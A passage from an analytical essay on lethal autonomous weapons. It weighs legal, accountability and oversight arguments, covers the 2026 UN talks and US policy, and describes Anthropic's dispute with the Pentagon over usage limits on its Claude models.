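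Armies that rely on people can have shared faults too. Israeli officers used one model of phone activity to estimate who was at home across the whole of Gaza, and its errors affected many strikes. An advantage of programs is that engineers can correct every copy once they find a fault. American forces in Iraq developed better checkpoint tactics in 2005, but the changes did not carry over to Afghanistan, where soldiers kept shooting drivers. Someone still has to notice a program's fault before it can be corrected. A person who approves each attack might notice after seeing a few strange targets, whereas an army that launches autonomous weapons and rarely visits the strike sites might not notice for months.

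### Judging people and circumstances

In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards" (quoted in Schmitt and Thurnher). Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on what the person is doing and why, and proportionality requires a judgement about the target's military value. A machine that cannot make either judgement would break the law wherever civilians are present.

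Human Rights Watch gave the example of a mother who runs after two children playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person might understand her fear and the children's game, while a machine might detect two armed figures and a third running towards it. People do not reliably recognise civilians either. American soldiers in Kunar attacked girls who were cutting grass, although helicopter pilots over Uruzgan did recognise brightly coloured clothes as a sign of civilians. Software can learn to look for such clothes too, if its developers anticipate the need before the weapon is deployed.

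Calling machines "unable" to comply with the law now looks too strong. In *WARBENCH*, the best language model complied about nine times in ten. But it was given written scenarios that told it what was there, and the small models that could run near the front did far worse. These results are much too weak to justify sending such a model into a town to find its own targets, but they give no reason to think machines will never be able to do this.

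Supporters also reply that the commander can make the legal judgement beforehand, so the machine only has to carry it out. This works while the circumstances stay the same. Suppose a commander activates a drone at nine in the morning to search a district for a rocket launcher until eleven, and a market there opens at ten. By half past ten, a strike could harm far more civilians than the commander reasonably expected at nine. The makers could program the drone to break off if it counts more than a set number of people. That would protect the shoppers in many cases, but the limit would be the same whether the launcher was empty or about to fire at a city.

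Schmitt and Thurnher think critics underestimate how far existing law already controls autonomous weapons. They accept that some would be unlawful in themselves and that the law would severely limit the use of others, so they see no need for a ban. This is persuasive as a statement of the law, but in practice each state would assess its own weapons, usually in secret. Their other argument, that a ban was premature because no such weapon had got past the design stage, is out of date.

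### Blame and refusal

Human Rights Watch also warns that nobody may be accountable for a wrongful attack by an autonomous weapon. Criminal law usually requires intent or knowledge. A commander who activates the weapon in good faith does not intend the wrongful attack it makes an hour later, a programmer may have had no way to foresee the attack, and punishing a machine is pointless.

According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an autonomous weapon always involves people, because someone sets its limits and someone decides to use it. A state could hold those people accountable for whatever they should have foreseen. The present system, in which humans approve targets, has not guaranteed that anyone answers for a mistake. The Pentagon held nobody accountable for the strike on the Ahmadi family in Kabul, and responsibility for Minab is spread over several agencies and many years. But human approval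 does leave at least one person who decided to attack that particular target, whom an investigator can question.

Another objection to autonomous targeting is that people can refuse orders. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and some of the survivors to protect them. A government that plans to attack civilians has to find people willing to do it, and needs fewer of them if its weapons can select and attack targets without an operator.

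Supporters could cite the same massacre, since machines feel none of the rage and hatred that Deptula blames for many killings of civilians. Autonomy would remove both the soldiers who murder against orders and those who refuse orders to murder. Which effect matters more depends largely on the orders. If commanders want to spare civilians, a machine that does only what they intend could prevent crimes. A government that wants to terrorise a city would want the machine for its obedience. Refusal was already a weak protection in Kherson, where Russian drone pilots hunted civilians on video. Nobody counts the soldiers who quietly decline to fire, so it is hard to say how much protection civilians would lose.

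### Autonomy within limits

A middle position between a ban and free use is that autonomous weapons are acceptable against certain targets or where there are no civilians. Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons designed to attack people, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It would allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles, in places without civilians, within a limited area and time, and with a person able to intervene.

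Lewis is more favourable to autonomy but similarly suggests that states begin with missions in which civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as undersea warfare and air defence, and learn from those before trying anything harder. American practice in 2012 was close to this. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the Pentagon then had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons other than supervised ones that protect crewed vehicles and bases.

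The argument for autonomous targeting in sparsely populated areas is that a weapon endangers few civilians if there are few for it to mistake for a target. Software that wrongly flags hundreds of civilians in a town will most likely flag none in a stretch of desert with three herders. Because this argument does not require the software to be very accurate, it is easier to defend than a general claim that machines identify targets better than soldiers do.

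Its weak point is that it depends on knowing civilians are absent. Commanders would get that information from the same sources that missed the families in Raqqa's basements and the school in Minab, and it has to remain true until the weapon strikes. Limiting the kind of target helps prevent misidentification but does less to prevent collateral damage, because a correctly identified tank may be parked beside a clinic. Air defence is also less safe than it sounds. Crews supervising automated systems have shot down airliners, and the Patriot mistook a friendly jet for a missile, although software ought to distinguish both kinds of aircraft easily.

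Some military users would find the limits too tight for the weapons to be useful. An enemy who knows that autonomous weapons may not enter towns will move into towns. The ban on attacking people would also rule out using these weapons against soldiers in trenches miles from any civilian. The ICRC supports the ban partly because it is unlawful to attack soldiers who have surrendered or are injured, and machines have difficulty recognising either condition. A state that accepted every limit could still remove them with a software update that outsiders would have trouble detecting.

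### Does the failure of approval make it unnecessary?

People approved the attacks in Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab. These cases do not show how often human approval prevents mistaken attacks, because they include only attacks that went ahead. Some supporters of autonomy conclude from them that civilians would be no worse off if nobody had to approve attacks, but this would follow only if approval stops few mistaken attacks.

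Suppose staff propose 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are mistakes, and the people who approve attacks stop 60 of the 100. Investigators will see only the 40 that went ahead, but without the approval step all 100 would have gone ahead.

Now suppose that a better machine proposes only 30 mistaken attacks. Using it without human approval would result in 30 mistakes, fewer than the earlier 40. But if people still checked its proposals and stopped even a third of the mistakes, there would be 20. Supporters of removing the people therefore can't rely only on showing that the machine does better alone than people did before. They would have to show that the human check has become worthless, or that it takes too much time or loses too many targets. The check does seem to have been nearly worthless in some of the Israeli units that used Lavender, because officers only listened for a male voice, but improving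 it could have been the remedy as easily as removing it.

Lewis, whose figures are often cited in this argument, does not draw that conclusion. Lewis argues that having a person at the trigger does not guarantee that civilians will be spared, and that human judgement works better when people also apply it earlier, in planning and target selection. The fall in deaths from airstrikes in Afghanistan after 2008 gives this some support, because it came while people were imposing more restrictions on attacks.

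### Do Gaza and Minab justify a ban?

Opponents of autonomous weapons also go beyond the evidence when they cite Lavender and Maven as reasons for a ban. Both were decision-support systems, and people approved the strikes. A treaty that required human approval for every attack would have permitted all of those strikes, so it could leave the worst practices untouched.

Cases such as Lavender, in which people approved the targets, are still relevant to autonomous weapons in a more limited way. Lavender was unreliable at telling fighters from civil defence workers, and an autonomous weapon that used the same data to choose its targets would probably make the same errors. Officers lowered the score needed to mark someone as a target when they ran short of names, and a commander could do the same with an autonomous weapon. The cases also show how armed forces behave when software gives them more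 targets than they can check. An army that allowed 20 seconds to check each person would be unlikely to impose strict limits on a weapon that needed no approval.

But they support rules for the software at least as much as a ban on the weapons. A requirement to check the evidence behind each name, or a stricter limit on civilian deaths, would have applied to what went wrong in Gaza. CSIS proposes treating software as an autonomous weapon if it assigns targets and decides when to strike, which would extend a ban to some of these systems. Lavender would probably fall outside that definition, since officers formally made both decisions.

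### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

Support for rules on autonomous weapons seemed to be growing in the autumn of 2026. In September, 130 states reached an agreement at talks in Geneva, which Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, describes as a first success. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Seven countries wanted 25 days of treaty negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower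 timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

The conference that had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November without a mandate to do so. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons, a position close to Schmitt and Thurnher's. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets.

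The 128 member states agreed that a group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument", and that they will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. This keeps the two-year timetable in Schialer's plan but drops the commitment to a treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the matter in a speech to the UN Security Council. In the title of the published speech, the ICRC (2026) called for no weapon to put hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

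The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters of a treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a treaty or open to negotiating one. Even a treaty with 98 members would not bind states that stayed out, which might include those with the most advanced weapons. It could still influence them, as the landmine treaty has to some extent, by making the weapons harder to buy and to defend in public.

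### American policy

As far as the published record shows, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is still Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023. It neither bans these weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the people who authorise or operate them must follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships.

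Deptula thinks the directive should reassure critics, since it already contains the kind of principles and limits that the UN General Assembly has called for. But it is an internal policy that a defence secretary can rewrite without asking Congress, and the cuts to the offices for protecting civilians showed how fast such arrangements can weaken. Its requirement for "appropriate" human judgment could also be met by a person who studies every target, or by one who sets an area and a time limit and then leaves the system to run unsupervised.

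In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its contracts for AI. American law does not ban autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts this term gives up the right to keep its models out of them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses of its Claude models, "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to agree to all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February, two days before the war with Iran began. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk" on 3 March. Three days later the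 department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon and the company disagree partly about who should set the limits. One can argue for the Pentagon that elected leaders and the law should decide how a country fights, and that a commander cannot depend on a supplier that reserves the right to object. In the company's favor, a maker may know better than its customer where a product fails, and it is normal for a business to refuse to sell a product for a particular job. A contract term is weak protection for civilians in any case, because it covers only one company's models and the military can buy from another.

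On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a security risk under a 2018 government purchasing law. The court did not decide whether Claude, or any other model, is fit to choose targets.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive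 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
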